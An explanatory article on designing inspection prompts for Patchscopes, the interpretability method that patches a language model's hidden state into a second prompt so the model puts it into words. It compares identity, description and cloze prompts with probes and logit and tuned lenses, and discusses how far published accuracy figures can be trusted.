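# Designing inspection prompts for decoding patched hidden states

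## What is an inspection prompt, and what happens when a hidden state is patched into it?

An inspection prompt is a short text that a researcher writes so that a language model will put one of its internal vectors into words. The researcher copies the vector out of one run of a model, inserts it into a second run on the inspection prompt, and reads the text that comes out. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, set out the general form of the technique, and Patchscopes has become its usual name. They called the second text the "target prompt". The term "inspection prompt" appears in an illustrated introduction to the method by Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*

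The most common alternative is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict one property from a model's internal vectors. It needs labelled examples and can only output labels that someone listed in advance. An inspection prompt yields open text without any training data. However, a second computation produces that text and adds material of its own, so interpreting a good answer takes some care.

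### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters and a vocabulary of 50,400 tokens. The model first turns each input token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through 28 layers, each of which outputs an updated vector for every token. A hidden state is the vector for one token position at one layer. A ten-token prompt therefore produces 280 hidden states in GPT-J, and a person cannot tell what any of them represents just by looking at the numbers.

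Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier positions to the current one: in "United States", it can bring into the hidden state of "States" the fact that "United" came before. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe MLPs as the part that often retrieves stored facts. The layer adds both results to the vector that came in:

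state after layer ℓ = state after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

A hidden state is a running total of everything the layers have added at that position. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) hypothesize in *SelfIE* that this additive structure keeps the vectors of different layers in a roughly common format, which would explain why the model can still interpret a vector from one layer at another.

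After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In models of this kind, information flows only forward along the text, so a hidden state can't reflect tokens that come after it.

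### The procedure, step by step

In *Patchscopes*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024) walk through a small example of checking whether a model has identified what the pronoun "It" refers to.

1. Run the model on the source prompt, which begins "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret…", and save the hidden state of "It" at layer 4.
2. Start a second run, on the inspection prompt "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?", and carry it up to a chosen layer, the target layer. The question mark is the placeholder.
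3. At the target layer, overwrite the hidden state of the question mark with the saved vector. Leave every other hidden state alone.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
5. Read the text that the model generates. In the example it is "Patchscopes".

The prompt follows a pattern of a word, an arrow, and the same word again. If an ordinary word stood in the last place, a model trained to predict the next token would repeat that word. After the overwriting, the upper layers process the vector from "It" in the last place instead, so the word that continues the pattern is whatever that vector represents. Caciularu and Ghandeharioun conclude that four layers were enough for the model to encode the referent of "It" in that hidden state. Because this is a single chosen example, it shows how the mechanism works but not how often it works.

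A longer answer takes several rounds of generation, and the vector has to be in place for all of them, so Chen and colleagues insert it again at every round. However, the patch changes nothing below the target layer, so the placeholder's own meaning remains there and can affect the later words of the answer.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe the setup with nine symbols. Four, (S, i, M, ℓ), identify the hidden state to inspect, and the other five, (T, i*, f, M*, ℓ*), specify how to inspect it.

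| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | source prompt | the text beginning "Patchscopes is robust" |
| i | position of the token to inspect | "It" |
| M | inspected model | the model under study |
| ℓ | source layer | 4 |
| T | inspection prompt | "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?" |
| i* | position of the placeholder | "?" |
| f | function applied to the vector on the way | identity (no change) |
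| M* | decoding model | the same model |
| ℓ* | target layer | the researcher's choice, often equal to ℓ |

Write h(i, ℓ) for the hidden state at position i and layer ℓ of the first run, and h̄(i*, ℓ*) for its counterpart in the second. Patching is then one replacement:

h̄(i*, ℓ*) ← f(h(i, ℓ))

When the inspected model and the decoding model are the same, f can be the identity function, which leaves the vector unchanged. Two different models may use vectors of different lengths or arrange information differently within them, so researchers have to fit a function f that translates between the two, typically a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted such a function to read hidden states of Vicuna 7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters, using the 13-billion-parameter version.

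The term "target model" can be confusing because papers use it differently. Ghandeharioun and colleagues use it for the decoding model, while Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, use it for the inspected model.

### What the prompt adds and what the upper layers add

The second run receives only the patched vector from the source prompt, so it has access to the rest of the source text only through what attention had added to that vector by layer ℓ. The topic and form of the answer therefore depend on the inspection prompt. For example, the hidden state of "States" from a passage that mentions the United States should lead the model to "dollar" when patched into "The official currency of x", and the same 4,096 numbers should lead it to "New York City" when patched into "The largest city in x".

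The idea is slightly older than the Patchscopes framework. Pal and colleagues took the hidden state at the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in" and moved it to the end of an unrelated phrase such as "Tell me something about". If the model then continues with "New York City", it must have recovered that from the one vector, since the new phrase gives no hint of it. They tried four generic phrases on GPT-J-6B and noted that some prompts work better than others. They also pointed out that a failed reading does not show that the information is missing, because it may be present in a less prominent form. A prompt they trained recovered more than their handwritten ones, which supports this point.

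A successful reading does not show whether the patched vector itself contained the answer. In the dollar example, the vector for "States" might contain the currency, or it might contain only the identity of the country, with the layers above the patch supplying the currency from the decoding model's own knowledge. The output is the same either way. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the later layers can add information, so the method does not guarantee that the vector stores everything the answer mentions. They claim only that the information can be decoded from the vector by the computation that follows the patch. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish, for complex probes, between a property that can be computed from a representation and one that the representation encodes.

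Li and colleagues tested this worry with invented people, each with a made-up home country, favourite food, favourite board game and so on. They trained a decoding model on biographies of these people. The inspected model, Llama 3.1 8B, was not trained on the biographies, so its hidden states could carry the people's names but no facts about them, and a faithful reading should have scored zero. Patchscopes still produced the "correct" country in 24% of cases, food in 38% and board game in 50%. Some of this is probably luck, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and an answer counted if it turned up at any target layer. In the reverse arrangement, where only the inspected model was trained on the facts and the data had more possible values, Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes. In these tests, at least, the facts in the answers were ones the decoding model had been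 trained on.

The decoding model's prior associations can also override information that the vector does contain. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a source prompt that calls a broccoli purple. They patch the hidden state of "broccoli" into a question about whether x is green or purple, and the model answers "green", the usual color of broccoli. Longer outputs can add more material that isn't in the vector, because a model that has begun a sentence tends to continue it. Chen and colleagues imagine a vector that yields "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". Perhaps only the first two words come from the vector, and the model would write the rest after "Mount Everest" anyway.

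### Why the target layer decides whether the prompt matters

The wording of the inspection prompt has no effect in one setting, the logit lens. This older technique takes a hidden state h from an intermediate layer and applies the unembedding matrix W_U to it directly, as if the model had stopped computing there. This gives a list of word probabilities, softmax(W_U h). Ghandeharioun and colleagues show that the logit lens is a Patchscope whose target layer is the last layer of the decoding model, ℓ* = L*.

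If the placeholder is the final token of the prompt and the researcher overwrites its hidden state after the last layer, no attention step remains that could combine the patched vector with the other tokens. The model only has to multiply that vector by W_U to get the scores that determine the next-token probabilities. The probabilities would be the same whether the prompt was a list of repeated words or a question about geography.

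If the researcher patches one layer lower, one round of attention remains in which the rest of the prompt can influence the result. Patching lower still leaves more rounds of attention and more MLPs that can retrieve facts. The choice of prompt therefore matters only when the target layer is below the last one, and the layers that make the prompt effective can also add knowledge from outside the vector. A researcher who wants to keep the decoding model's contribution small can use the logit lens, but it gives single tokens instead of sentences. It also assumes that an intermediate hidden state already has the format that the output step expects, which Barez and colleagues name as its critical limitation.

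Hussein and colleagues offer rules of thumb for choosing the layer but say that general design guidelines do not exist yet. When the source and target models are the same, they start with the target layer equal to the source layer. For open-ended text, they may use a target layer earlier than the source layer. Late target layers seem less useful to them, probably because the model has by then shifted from interpreting its input to producing output.

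### Four kinds of inspection prompt

Most inspection prompts in the literature belong to one of four kinds.

- An **identity prompt** shows the model a few repetitions and ends in the placeholder, as in "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?". The expected output is a name for whatever the vector stands for, usually a single token.
- A **description prompt** lists names with short descriptions. The one that Ghandeharioun and colleagues used begins "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", goes on to Samsung and ends in x. The model continues with a description of the patched entity.
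- A **question-style prompt** addresses a chat model. Chen and colleagues put the placeholder where a user's message would stand and follow it with "Please repeat the previous message". In most of their experiments, on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, they instead wrote the opening of the model's answer themselves: "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". Such a pre-written opening is a prefill.
- A **cloze prompt** is an unfinished phrase that the model completes, such as "The official currency of x".

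Cloze prompts are the narrowest of the four, since each targets one attribute, which the researcher must choose beforehand. This also makes them the easiest to score. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested them on GPT-J-6B with 12 relations and 1,453 examples, using only facts the model could state when prompted normally. The hidden states came from the last token of the subject's name in passages of Wikipedia text. Averaged over source layers, the cloze prompts did significantly better than a trained probe on six of the relations. Their accuracy was 47.8% on company CEOs against the probe's 5.0%, and 51.0% on currencies against 17.7%. The probe was clearly ahead on one relation, the category an object belongs to, with 65.6% against 54.8%. The comparison favours the prompts somewhat. Half of the relations had fewer than 40 examples for training a probe, and the probe gave only one answer per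 hidden state, whereas a cloze prompt counted as correct if the answer appeared within 20 generated tokens at any target layer. Figures from Li and colleagues for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct show how much the "any target layer" rule can matter. Under that rule, and averaged over source layers 1 to 15, Patchscopes scored 31% on currencies and 73% on athletes' sports. With source layer 15 and the first layer as the only target, the scores were about 10% and 20%.

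## How does a prompt of repeated tokens make the model name what a vector encodes?

An identity prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, and the patched vector supplies the word that the model repeats. Unlike a cloze prompt, an identity prompt doesn't specify an attribute.

### Building the prompt

Ghandeharioun and colleagues write the prompt as "tok1→tok1; tok2→tok2; …; tok_k", where the last item is the placeholder. Each repeated pair before it is a demonstration, so "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?" has three. The vector goes in at the layer it came from, without any transformation.

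The demonstration tokens were chosen at random, which makes repetition the only obvious rule. An animal, a number and a greeting have nothing in common except that each appears twice. After "cat->cat; dog->dog; horse->horse", a model might also infer that the last word should be an animal, which would bias the reading.

The prompt stops at the placeholder, so strictly the pattern continues with an arrow and then the repeated word. This hardly matters if you generate several tokens and skip the arrow. It matters more when only the first token counts, because the patched vector then has to make the repeated word more likely than the arrow. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) avoids the problem by leaving out the arrows and writing each random token twice, "[A] [A]; [B] [B]; ...; [?]", so that the repeat comes immediately after the placeholder. *From Tokens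 to Words* (2024), a study of how models assemble words from fragments, replaces the demonstrations with the instruction "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". The vector goes in at X, and the answer begins after "2)".

### Why the model repeats a vector it has never seen

Language models can pick up a rule from examples in the prompt and apply it to a new case, an ability called in-context learning. Part of this ability comes from induction heads. A head is one of the parallel units in a layer's attention, and an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. The content of an identity prompt's placeholder has usually not occurred before, so induction heads are not enough. The model has to use a more abstract rule, that the second item is the same as the first, whatever the first is.

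Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied how models handle rules of this kind, using prompts of three-token patterns made from arbitrary words. The patterns followed either ABA or ABB, and the model had to complete the last one. Earlier work had found three groups of attention heads that do this in sequence. Abstraction heads turn the tokens into variables, induction heads continue the sequence of variables, and retrieval heads fetch the token that the predicted variable stands for. If an identity prompt relies on similar heads, the retrieval step should fetch whatever occupies the slot, including a patched vector.

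One of Wessel's experiments supports the idea that the rule is separate from the words that illustrate it. Wessel took the outputs of the induction heads from a prompt with ten examples and inserted them into a prompt with one example. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on ABA to 83%, whether or not the two prompts shared any words. The separation was less complete in two smaller models, Gemma 2-2B and Qwen 3-4B, which kept 69% and 52% of the improvement when the prompts shared no words. These results make the copying explanation plausible but don't prove it for the identity prompt, because none of the prompts tested contained a patched vector.

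*From Tokens to Words* tested repetition directly on patched vectors, using words that had no vocabulary entry of their own and so reached the model as several tokens. The vector from each word's last token went into the input of the repetition prompt, and the model had to generate all the word's tokens to succeed. Llama2-7B did so in 64% of cases with vectors from layers 5 to 7, although it had never received such vectors as input. It repeated 77.4% of the words correctly from at least one layer. The model may not store the remaining 22.6% as units, as the paper suggests, or this particular prompt may have failed to elicit them.

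A hidden state contains many pieces of information at once, but the model outputs a single ranking of the vocabulary, and researchers usually read only the top token. "What the vector most strongly encodes" therefore means only the token that scores highest here after the remaining layers have processed the vector.

### Current token or next token?

The token at the top of that ranking changes with the source layer. A hidden state starts as the vector for the token at its position, but the model is trained to predict the next token. Somewhere across the layers, the hidden state has to change from representing the current token to representing the next.

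In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer at which this happens by applying the logit lens to all 26 layers of Gemma 2-2B. One of their examples is "musical chord into the intensities of its", from a Wikipedia article on the Fourier transform. These are the results for two of the positions:

| Layers | Reading at "musical" (next token: "chord") | Reading at "chord" (next token: "into") |
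|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | musical | chord |
| 10 | musical | chords |
| 11–17 | musical | itself |
| 18–20 | musical | into |
| 21–26 | instrument | into |

As the layers progress, the state at "chord" decodes to the current word, then to an uninformative "itself", and then to the next word. The state at "musical" decodes to the current word until layer 20, and then to something close to "chord" but not quite right. Across 1,000 sequences of Wikipedia text, Lys and colleagues found that the transition from current to next word happens around layer 17 in Gemma 2-2B. They found a similar transition at other depths in Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, and they stress that there is no sharp boundary, even within one text.

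The layer 17 threshold does not carry over to identity prompts. The logit lens can recover the current token in Gemma only because Gemma uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score its output. The reading method also seems to affect the depth at which recovery peaks. With the repetition prompt, *From Tokens to Words* found that recovery of the current word peaked at layer 7 of Llama2-7B and then declined. When the researchers instead compared hidden states with the model's input vectors, using ordinary words they had split artificially, recovery peaked at layer 15. The two tests used different sets of words, which may explain part of this gap.

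The output can also be neither the current token nor the next one. In the example from the previous section, the vector for "It" gave "Patchscopes", which the pronoun refers to. In another example from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, the vector for "CEO" comes from "Amazon's former CEO attended Oscars", and the model outputs "Jeff Bezos" rather than "CEO" or "attended". The hidden state had therefore combined "CEO" with the words before it, or at least contained enough information for the upper layers to derive the name.

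To interpret an output, a researcher needs to compare it with the source token and with the token that the model would have predicted next in the source text. An output that matches the predicted token shows what the model was about to write, but it may indicate very little about how the model represented the current word. This representation is hard to distinguish from the prediction when the expected answer is also the likely next token. At the end of "The capital of France is", for example, "Paris" could be either a stored fact about the subject or the predicted next token. Using source texts in which the current token, its referent and the next token all differ avoids this ambiguity.

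The shift may also explain why, in the cloze tests, most of the cases where a trained probe did better came from late source layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the subject's attributes become less accessible in those layers because the vector has moved towards the next token. They cite earlier work in which a linear method for reading attributes stayed accurate in late layers only when the next token was the attribute itself.

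### The next-token test

The main quantitative test of the identity prompt uses this shift. Ghandeharioun and colleagues measured how well one can predict a model's next token from a hidden state at an earlier layer. They used LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B, with 12,000 random samples from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They trained one of the competing methods on 10,000 of the samples and used the other 2,000 for evaluation. They cut the texts to random lengths so that the hidden states came from different positions.

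For each text, let p^L be the model's actual next-token probabilities after its last layer L, and p̃^ℓ the probabilities estimated from the hidden state at layer ℓ. The test uses two scores.

- **Precision@1** is the share of texts for which the two distributions have the same top token: argmax p̃^ℓ = argmax p^L. Higher is better.
- **Surprisal** is −log p^L(t̃), where t̃ is the top token of the estimate. It measures how unlikely the model itself finds the estimated token. Lower is better.

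Suppose the model gives "dollar" a probability of 0.6, "currency" 0.3 and "banana" 0.00001. Precision@1 counts "currency" and "banana" as equally wrong. Surprisal, with natural logarithms, is about 0.5 for "dollar", 1.2 for "currency" and 11.5 for "banana", so it penalizes a near miss much less. Even a perfect estimate has some surprisal unless the model gives one token a probability of 1.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the identity prompt, which needed no training, with the logit lens and a version of the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction before the output step. To train this correction, they fitted a matrix A and a vector b for each layer to minimize the squared distance between A·h^ℓ + b and the final hidden state h^L.

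From layer 10 upward, the identity prompt did better than both lenses in all four models. The gain reached 98% in layers 18 to 22. This is presumably a relative gain, which would mean the prompt nearly doubled the score at best. Every method did poorly in the first ten layers, where the tuned lens was slightly ahead and the identity prompt was about level with the logit lens. Layer 10 falls at different relative depths in different models, about a third of the way through GPT-J's 28 layers but only a quarter of the way through LLaMA2 13B's 40.

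Ghandeharioun and colleagues expected low scores in the early layers because the model is still gathering context there. The scoring rule probably lowers the scores too, because it accepts only the next token and counts a correct reading of the current token as an error. The low scores therefore do not show that the prompt works poorly on early hidden states in general. The 64% from layers 5 to 7 in *From Tokens to Words*, with a related prompt and a different target, suggests otherwise.

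The prompt can also recover next-token information from a smaller model when its vectors are patched into a larger model of the same family. This requires a trained mapping to translate the vectors, so the prompt loses its advantage of needing no training. Precision was highest when the source and target layers corresponded, and patching into an early layer of the larger model worked best.

### What the comparison with the lenses measures

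The identity prompt applies more computation to the vector than the lenses do. After a patch at layer 20 of a 40-layer model, another 20 layers process the vector, while the logit lens skips them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out this difference, which affects how to interpret the result.

When the model processes the source text normally, its upper layers receive the hidden state at the last position and can also attend to the earlier tokens. In the second run, the same upper layers receive the same vector but can attend only to the identity prompt. If both runs produce the same next token, the vector already contained what the upper layers needed from the source text. As in the dollar example, though, those layers may still have computed much of the prediction, so it need not have been complete in the vector. The logit lens is a more direct test of when the prediction is complete,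 even though its score is lower.

The tuned lens in this comparison also differs from the usual one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open models can explain closed ones, follows Belrose and colleagues, who introduced the method and trained the lens to minimise KL(p_final ‖ p_lens), a measure of how far the lens's next-token probabilities are from the model's own. The lens in the Patchscopes test is instead trained to reproduce the whole final hidden state, including parts that hardly affect the next token. A lens trained directly on the probabilities might have scored better, so the margin over the tuned lens applies only to this version.

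*MicroLens* (2026) lists a newer lens, the J-lens, which uses the average Jacobian from a given layer to the top of the model. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in one vector affect another. The average Jacobian needs to be estimated only once, on ordinary web text. The 2024 results predate the J-lens, so they don't show how an identity prompt would compare with it.

### How many demonstrations, and which ones?

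Ghandeharioun and colleagues drew k at random between 1 and 10, rather than optimising the number of demonstrations, and filled the prompt with random tokens. In their formula, the last of the k tokens is the placeholder, so "cat, 135, hello, ?" corresponds to k = 4, and k = 1 would leave no demonstrations. Anyone who repeats the experiment should report the number of complete pairs instead of k.

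To check whether the choice of prompt matters, the next-token test was repeated on LLaMA2 13B using five prompts with different random tokens and lengths. Precision@1 and surprisal were fairly stable across the five, most clearly in the upper layers.

They also ran a control without demonstrations, made up of contentless padding tokens followed by a single token that received the vector. The padding kept that token at the same position as in the source text, since a change of position can itself affect the model's computation. The control did worse overall than the identity prompts, even though it also runs the vector through all the remaining layers. The extra computation therefore can't explain the whole benefit, and the text before the placeholder must contribute something.

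It is less certain that the repetition in that text is what helps. A long row of padding is an unusual input for a language model and might itself make the results worse. A stricter control would keep the same words but break the pattern, such as "cat->135; 135->hello; hello->cat; ?". If that prompt worked equally well, the benefit would come from having ordinary text in the prompt rather than from copying.

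The five-prompt test has a similar gap because the prompts' length and choice of tokens changed together. A difference between two prompts could come from either one, and opposite effects could cancel out. All five prompts also used the same format, including the arrow and semicolon, and all ran on one model. The stability in the upper layers is the least surprising part of the result, because a vector from a late layer already points towards the next token and few layers remain in which the prompt could influence it. In Gemma 2-2B, the strongest retrieval head that Wessel found is in layer 18 of 26, so a vector patched in above that layer arrives too late for the head to act on it. The lower layers would be a harder test of robustness because the demonstrations have more layers in which to affect the result.

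No published test seems to vary only k, or only the separator, with patched vectors. The closest evidence comes from Wessel's tests on patterns of ordinary words. On the rule ABA, Gemma 2-2B was right in 17% of cases after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten. Llama 3.1 8B was right in 60% after one. The rule ABB is more like an identity prompt because its last token repeats the one before it, and Gemma got 57% of those cases right after one example.

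These numbers rose because the examples strengthened a process that was already largely in place. Mostly the same heads produced the answer with one example as with ten, but the effect of individual heads on the answer grew up to eightfold. The steepest growth came between two and four examples. When Wessel copied the outputs of these heads from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt, Gemma's accuracy on ABA rose from 17% to 88%. So the model had most of what it needed to follow the rule, but one example did not activate it strongly enough.

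This suggests that a single demonstration is risky in an identity prompt, at least for a model of around two billion parameters. Three or four are a sensible starting point, since adding more helped only a little in Wessel's task. It is unknown whether these numbers hold for patched vectors, because a vector from the middle of a model may be harder to copy than an ordinary word. Longer prompts also contain more words that can leak into the output. To deal with this, researchers have compared several identity prompts and kept only the output they share.

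### An intermediate result is a different target

A prompt that succeeds at predicting the next token may still fail to recover the intermediate results the model computed to reach it. Khandelwal and Pavlick found this difference when studying two-step tasks, written as g(f(x)). In one task, the model must give the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, so "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". They asked whether the intermediate word, f(x), appears inside the model before the answer does.

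They relied mainly on the logit lens and repeated the analysis with their arrow-free identity prompt on Llama 3 3B. They warn that the original identity prompt was designed to recover the next token better than the logit lens does, which is "not perfectly aligned" with finding intermediate results. At each layer they recorded the reciprocal rank of every candidate's first token, which is 1 if the token ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on, so an intermediate word can register even when the final answer outranks it.

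Both methods led to similar conclusions about which tasks involve a visible intermediate step. With the identity prompt, however, the intermediate result and the final answer often grew in the same layers, so their order is harder to establish. This is possibly because the layers above the patch continue the computation. A vector that contains "authentic" and some trace of the instruction to translate may be decoded as "auténtico", even if the model had not yet translated the word in the source run.

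Khandelwal and Pavlick's main hypothesis was that they would find fewer intermediate steps in tasks where a single fixed shift takes the input's vector to the answer's vector. The logit lens results fitted this hypothesis better than the identity prompt results, with an r² across tasks of 0.65 compared with 0.30, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit. The researchers suggest that intermediate results may be stored in a form that the logit lens picks up better. The gap doesn't show which method was more accurate, though, because there was no independent measure of how strongly each intermediate word was present.

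A separate intervention gave better evidence that the intermediate words were real. Khandelwal and Pavlick took a hidden state from a run in which the model was translating a different word's antonym into German, and patched it into a run of the Spanish task. This made the Spanish translation of that antonym more likely, so the patched state must have contained information about the antonym, which the model used in the Spanish run.

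## How do example descriptions get the model to describe an entity?

An identity prompt works best when a single token can name what the vector represents. Many entities have longer names, and a vector from an early layer may represent something with no name, such as a kind of royal title. A description prompt lists names with short descriptions, so the model can answer with a phrase.

### What the three examples fix

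Ghandeharioun and colleagues drew three entities at random and used a software tool to fetch their short descriptions from Wikipedia.

| Name | Description | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Syria | Country in the Middle East | 5 |
| Leonardo DiCaprio | American actor | 2 |
| Samsung | South Korean multinational major appliance and consumer electronics corporation | 9 |

In the prompt, a colon joins each name to its description, a comma separates the entries, and the placeholder x comes last.

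All three descriptions are noun phrases with no verb or opening article, which is a strong cue for a short, encyclopedia-style label. A colon follows every name, so the model should write a colon after x and then a description. The examples are a country, a person and a company, which have too little in common to indicate what type of entity should come fourth. Pythia 12B described the Titanic as a "British passenger ship" and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as a "1984 novel by George Orwell", although the prompt contains neither a ship nor a book.

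The main example uses the source text "Diana, Princess of Wales" and Vicuna 13B, with the vector for "Wales" patched in at the layer it came from. The prompt stayed the same throughout. The model wrote "Country in the United Kingdom" at layers 1 and 2 and "Country in Europe" at layer 3. It described a title held by queens at layer 4, the title of the Prince of Wales's wife at layer 5, and Diana herself at layer 6. The first five answers follow the template, with a colon and then a bare noun phrase. The sixth starts with Diana's name and dates, then mentions her beauty and humanitarian work, so the three demonstrations make the format likely but don't guarantee it.

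Some of the wording may come from the demonstrations. "Country in" also opens the description of Syria, and Pythia 12B described Will Smith as "American actor", the same phrase the prompt uses for DiCaprio. Both answers are correct and the phrases are common, so we can't tell from these outputs whether the model copied the phrases. A researcher who expects the answer to be an actor could replace DiCaprio with an entity of another type and see if the answer changes.

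The text before the colon also shows how the model interpreted the placeholder. With the layer 1 vector from "Will Smith", Vicuna 13B continued "sonian: National museum and research complex", and with the one from "Queen Victoria" it wrote "s Secret" and described the lingerie company. In both cases, it treated the placeholder as the start of a longer name, completed the name and described the result. From layer 3, both continuations began with the colon and described the right person. The decoding model probably produced "Smithsonian" because it is a famous name that starts with "Smith", so the output is weak evidence that the inspected model represented a museum.

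### Getting the answer to state the name

An answer like "American actor" doesn't identify which actor the vector represents. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) needed the name in *Hopping Too Late* because they were studying whether a model given questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" works out "John Lennon" internally on the way to "Yoko Ono". Their version of the prompt turns each description into a sentence, as in "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East". Each name appears twice, which adds the repetition rule of an identity prompt, so the model should state the entity's name before describing it.

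They took the vector at the end of "The spouse of the performer of Imagine" from each source layer, patched it into every target layer and sampled three outputs each time. A source layer counted as a success if any of its outputs was about the right entity. In six LLaMA and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters, they decoded the intermediate entity in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered the full question correctly. This rule is generous, since it allows 120 attempts per source layer in a 40-layer model. Scoring by name can also count false successes. A vector that represents only the song could produce "Imagine is a song by John Lennon", so the name should count only if it comes straight after the colon.

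Biran and colleagues say this is the same prompt as in the Patchscopes paper, but the wording differs. *CaKE* (2025), a paper on editing the facts language models have learned, also credits the Patchscopes paper for its prompt, but uses the full sentences and separates them with full stops instead of commas. No published comparison of the three versions seems to exist.

The number and choice of examples are also untested. Ghandeharioun and colleagues varied the demonstrations only for identity prompts and kept the same three entities, Syria, DiCaprio and Samsung, in the description prompt. Later papers reused these entities, so agreement among their results can't show that other examples would work equally well.

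### Scoring a description

To measure how well the prompt works, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested it on the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities in PopQA, a dataset of questions about well-known and obscure subjects. The source prompt was the entity's name alone. They patched the vector for the name's last token from each of the first ten layers of Vicuna 13B and used ROUGE-L to compare the output with the entity's Wikipedia description.

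ROUGE-L depends on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The usual version combines two ratios:

P = LCS / words in the output

R = LCS / words in the reference

ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "American actor and rapper". These three invented outputs show the problem with counting words:

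| Output | LCS | ROUGE-L | Right person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American actor | 2 | 0.67 | Yes, but incomplete |
| American singer and dancer | 2 | 0.50 | No |
| Film star who also makes hip-hop | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The second output gets half marks for having the right form. In the PopQA test, the demonstrations and the references both come from Wikipedia, so a model that copies the demonstrations' style will tend to use the same stock words in the same order as the reference, even when it describes the wrong entity. The score also penalizes detail. The layer 6 answer about Diana is the most informative of the series, but most of its words would be missing from a short reference, which lowers P.

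Average scores rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, possibly because of interference from the placeholder. Rare entities scored much lower than popular ones. Sentence-BERT scores, which compare texts by meaning instead of exact wording, followed similar trends. The prompt was the same at every layer, so the boost to scores from style should be roughly constant, which makes the differences between layers more trustworthy than the scores themselves. The gap between popular and rare entities is harder to interpret, because the vectors for rare entities may contain less information or the decoding model may know less about those entities.

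A language model can also do the scoring. In their illustrated version of the experiment, Hussein and colleagues patched each vector into the first layer and asked PaLM 2, a Google model, to rate from 1 to 10 how closely the output matched the Wikipedia description in meaning. Such a judge can give credit for a paraphrase, but Hussein and colleagues don't report how well its ratings agree with human ratings.

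### Describing a task instead of an entity

With different demonstrations, the same layout can describe other things. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2025) applies it to continuous prompts, which are series of vectors trained to make a model perform a task, in place of a written instruction. The vectors don't correspond to words, so people can't read them. The method, InSPEcT, runs the model on a continuous prompt, saves the hidden states at one layer and patches them into a row of placeholders, one for each vector.

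The template is "task: labels | task: labels | task: labels | x x x x". One example description is "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear". Ramati and colleagues wrote eight such descriptions, none for the tasks under study, and sampled from them to build the prompts.

They trained continuous prompts of 7, 14, 28 and 56 vectors for LLaMA2-7B-Chat, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct. The results cover four tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews into two classes (SST-2) or five (SST-5), classifying news by topic (AGNews), and telling subjective from objective text (Subj). They left out a fifth task, classifying question types, because its continuous prompts performed poorly and were hard to interpret. One 14-vector prompt for SST-2 produced "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative", which is accurate and fits the template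 exactly.

Class Rate is the share of the task's labels that appear in the output. ROUGE-1 measures the output's word overlap, regardless of order, with the closest of 8 to 10 reference descriptions. The best outputs reached a Class Rate of 1.0 and a ROUGE-1 of 0.8 to 0.9. Average scores generally rose with the accuracy and length of the continuous prompt, although the LLaMA 3 models' scores dropped slightly for the most accurate prompts.

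Class Rate does not penalize extra labels, so "World, Technology, Business, Sports, and Politics" gets full marks for AGNews, which has no politics class. An output could score well on ROUGE-1 by matching the format of the references while missing the task. Ramati and colleagues therefore removed common function words before scoring, but words such as "text" and "classify" remain. The researchers also asked four graduate students to rate the accuracy of 218 outputs from 1 to 4, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with ROUGE-1. A high ROUGE-1 score did not guarantee an accurate description. Of the 36 outputs that scored at least 0.8, none got the lowest rating, but half got a 2 and only four got a 4.

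Each continuous prompt was decoded with three inspection prompts that used different demonstrations. The reported scores average over the three, so they don't show how much the choice of demonstrations matters. A separate test on LLaMA2-7B-Chat removed the demonstrations, leaving either an empty prompt or the filler text "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet". With the empty prompt, an AGNews prompt still produced "World! Business! Technology! Entertainment! Sports!", and an SST-2 prompt produced a passage about a positive film review. The format varied widely, and some outputs were garbled. This suggests that the demonstrations mainly supply the format and the vectors supply the topic, but the evidence is only nine outputs from various layers. The AGNews list also continued with fashion, travel and gaming, and a list that long is likely to include the right labels.

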